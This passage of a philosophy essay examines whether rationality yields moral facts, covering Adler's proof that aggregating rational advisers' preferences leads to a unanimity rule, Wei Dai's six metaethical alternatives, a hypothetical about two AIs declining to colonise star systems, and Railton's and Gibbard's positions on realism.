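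Adler first considers an argument Smith gave in 1997 for expecting such people to agree. Smith claimed that a rational justification for a desire is one that other people could also recognise as a justification. Adler imagines one person who prefers Renaissance painting because it fits the values she has held since childhood, and another who prefers modern painting for the same kind of reason. Each can recognise the other's justification, but they still disagree. The same can happen with moral preferences, such as how much general well-being to give up for greater equality. To prevent this, Smith would have to rule out justifications that refer to the person who gives them. Adler allows that someone could reasonably believe that rationality requires this, but nothing in the ordinary idea of rationality clearly requires it.

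If the advisers can disagree, we need a rule for turning their preferences into moral facts. Adler proposes these conditions:

- If every adviser prefers one option to another, it is morally better.
- If every adviser finds one option at least as good as another, it is at least as good.
- Every adviser counts equally.
- How two options compare depends only on how the advisers compare those two.
- The moral ranking is transitive, although it may have gaps.

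Majority voting fails because it can produce a circle, as it did with the three rankings of the job contracts. Adler proves that if there are more than two options and the advisers could have any transitive preferences, only one rule meets all the conditions. Under this rule, one option is at least as good as another if and only if every adviser thinks so.

Adler compares three policies that are the same except that one causes physical injuries, another a loss of liberty, and another pain. If 99 out of 100 advisers consider the loss of liberty worse than the pain but one disagrees, neither of those two policies is morally better. We might not expect disagreement about some other choices. Adler finds it hard to believe that any adviser would prefer torturing 100,000 babies to torturing ten, or ten to none. A majority vote might work where the advisers' possible preferences are limited in this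 way. But suppose the same pattern of preferences must always produce the same moral ranking, and advisers could disagree in any way about enough other choices. Then the rule of unanimity applies to every choice with more than two options.

So moral facts of this kind could exist without full agreement, which Smith had doubted. But what the advisers unanimously agree on depends heavily on who they are. Suppose we included every possible rational agent, and one of them wanted everyone to suffer, himself included. He would be impartial, and his vote alone would leave torturing ten babies and torturing none unranked. Without him, torture ranks as worse, but only because the advisers care about babies.

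### Wei Dai's six alternatives

Wei Dai (2014), in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, lists six ways in which rationality and value could be related, without choosing between them.

| Dai's label | Facts about what is rational? | Facts about what everyone should value? | Where values come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Realist and internalist | Yes | Yes | Most advanced civilisations discover the facts and adopt the values |
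| 2. Realist and externalist | Yes | Yes | The facts motivate only part of each mind, so beings combine shared moral values with values of their own |
| 3. Relativist | Yes | No | There are right ways to turn emotions and intuitions into preferences |
| 4. Subjectivist | Yes | No | Each person's own reflection leads to a stable result |
| 5. Moral anti-realist | Yes | No | Reflection can lead the same person to different results |
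| 6. Normative anti-realist | No | No | There are no facts about how to choose either |

In alternatives 3, 4 and 5, there are facts about rationality but no facts about what everyone should value. Dai says this explicitly about alternative 5 and implies it about 3 and 4. If any of these alternatives is possible, facts about rationality aren't enough to establish moral realism.

The three alternatives differ in what they imply for someone whose preferences are inconsistent. Under alternative 3, there could be a correct way for the job candidate to resolve her circular preferences. Dai finds this plausible because it would be strange if there were facts about what is rational but none about how to become rational. Under alternative 4, there is no correct method, but she will settle on one order if she thinks for long enough. Under alternative 5, the order she settles on might depend on whether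 she had a cup of coffee before she started. None of the three implies that her final order is better than one another candidate reaches from a different starting point.

*Science-informed normativity* suggests asking how far people's values would converge as they understood the world better. For example, an egoist convinced by Parfit's argument that being the same person over time is a matter of degree might start to care about people who are only partly his future self. That would bring his values closer to a utilitarian's. But better understanding can also make values diverge. Two people who both oppose coercion might come to see the mind as a collection of competing parts. One might then object when a person's conscience coerces her other desires, while the second might still object only to coercion between people.

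Even widespread agreement wouldn't prove alternative 1. One reader of Dai's essay pointed out that intelligent beings might share preferences because of how they evolved. If every species that cared nothing for its young had died out, the survivors would all care for their young, whether or not there was a fact that they should.

### Keeping bargains separate

Dai limits his essay to morality in the sense of what one should value, leaving out cooperation and compromise. Alternative 1 therefore doesn't cover cases where most intelligent beings merge their preferences in a grand bargain with agents they never meet, like the one Oesterheld proposed. This restriction is sensible because otherwise beings with opposite values could make alternative 1 true by agreeing to act on a common utility function, even though no fact would favour any of their original values.

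A question posted on LessWrong in November 2025 challenged this separation. It describes two AIs that both decide not to occupy a large number of star systems. One expects to do better by leaving room for others, perhaps because distant civilisations will reward it. The other cares about the alien civilisations that would never develop if it occupied those star systems. Since both AIs behave the same way, an observer would struggle to tell which decision comes from decision theory and which from ethics.

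This is a difficulty for an observer, but the two systems still have different values, like the two shopkeepers who both gave the right change.

The post also argues from history that decision theory probably played little part in creating modern ethics, since the United Nations made genocide a crime in 1948, two years before anyone described the Prisoner's Dilemma. The post suggests that many ethical systems rest on truths about evolution, human nature and how groups of agents work, and concludes that one of Dai's first three alternatives probably holds for human ethics. But people can learn that cooperation benefits them without having a theory of it, just as they used levers before they understood the physics. And even if a value spread because it helped societies survive, that would explain why people hold it without showing that they should.

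### Realism without rational agreement

A moral realist doesn't have to defend the argument from rationality. Railton believes there are moral facts and that we discover them in much the same way as scientific ones, but he denies that every rational person has a reason to act on them. He discusses Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it suits him. The knave can understand that cheating is unjust, and even rely on this knowledge when he decides whom to trust, without caring about justice. Similarly, smoking is unhealthy even for a man who doesn't care about his health.

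On this kind of view, Caligula's values could be worse than a kind ruler's even though he has made no mistake in reasoning. The realist would need something other than a consistency test to find this out, such as studying what makes lives go well or badly.

Realism also doesn't guarantee a ranking of values. A realist might believe only that certain actions are wrong, whatever the person doing them wants. She might think that many pairs of values are unranked, as the lawyer's and the poet's careers may be. Railton himself expects that no single kind of life will suit everyone.

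Ranking values doesn't require realism either. Gibbard opposes cruelty even in imagined cases where he would want to be cruel, so he can rank kindness above cruelty whatever he would prefer in those cases. An anti-realist can do the same, and can argue for kindness, teach it to her children and help to overthrow Caligula. If Caligula ranks cruelty first from within his own outlook, she can say he is wrong, meaning that she condemns his ranking. A realist will add that he has missed a fact about value.
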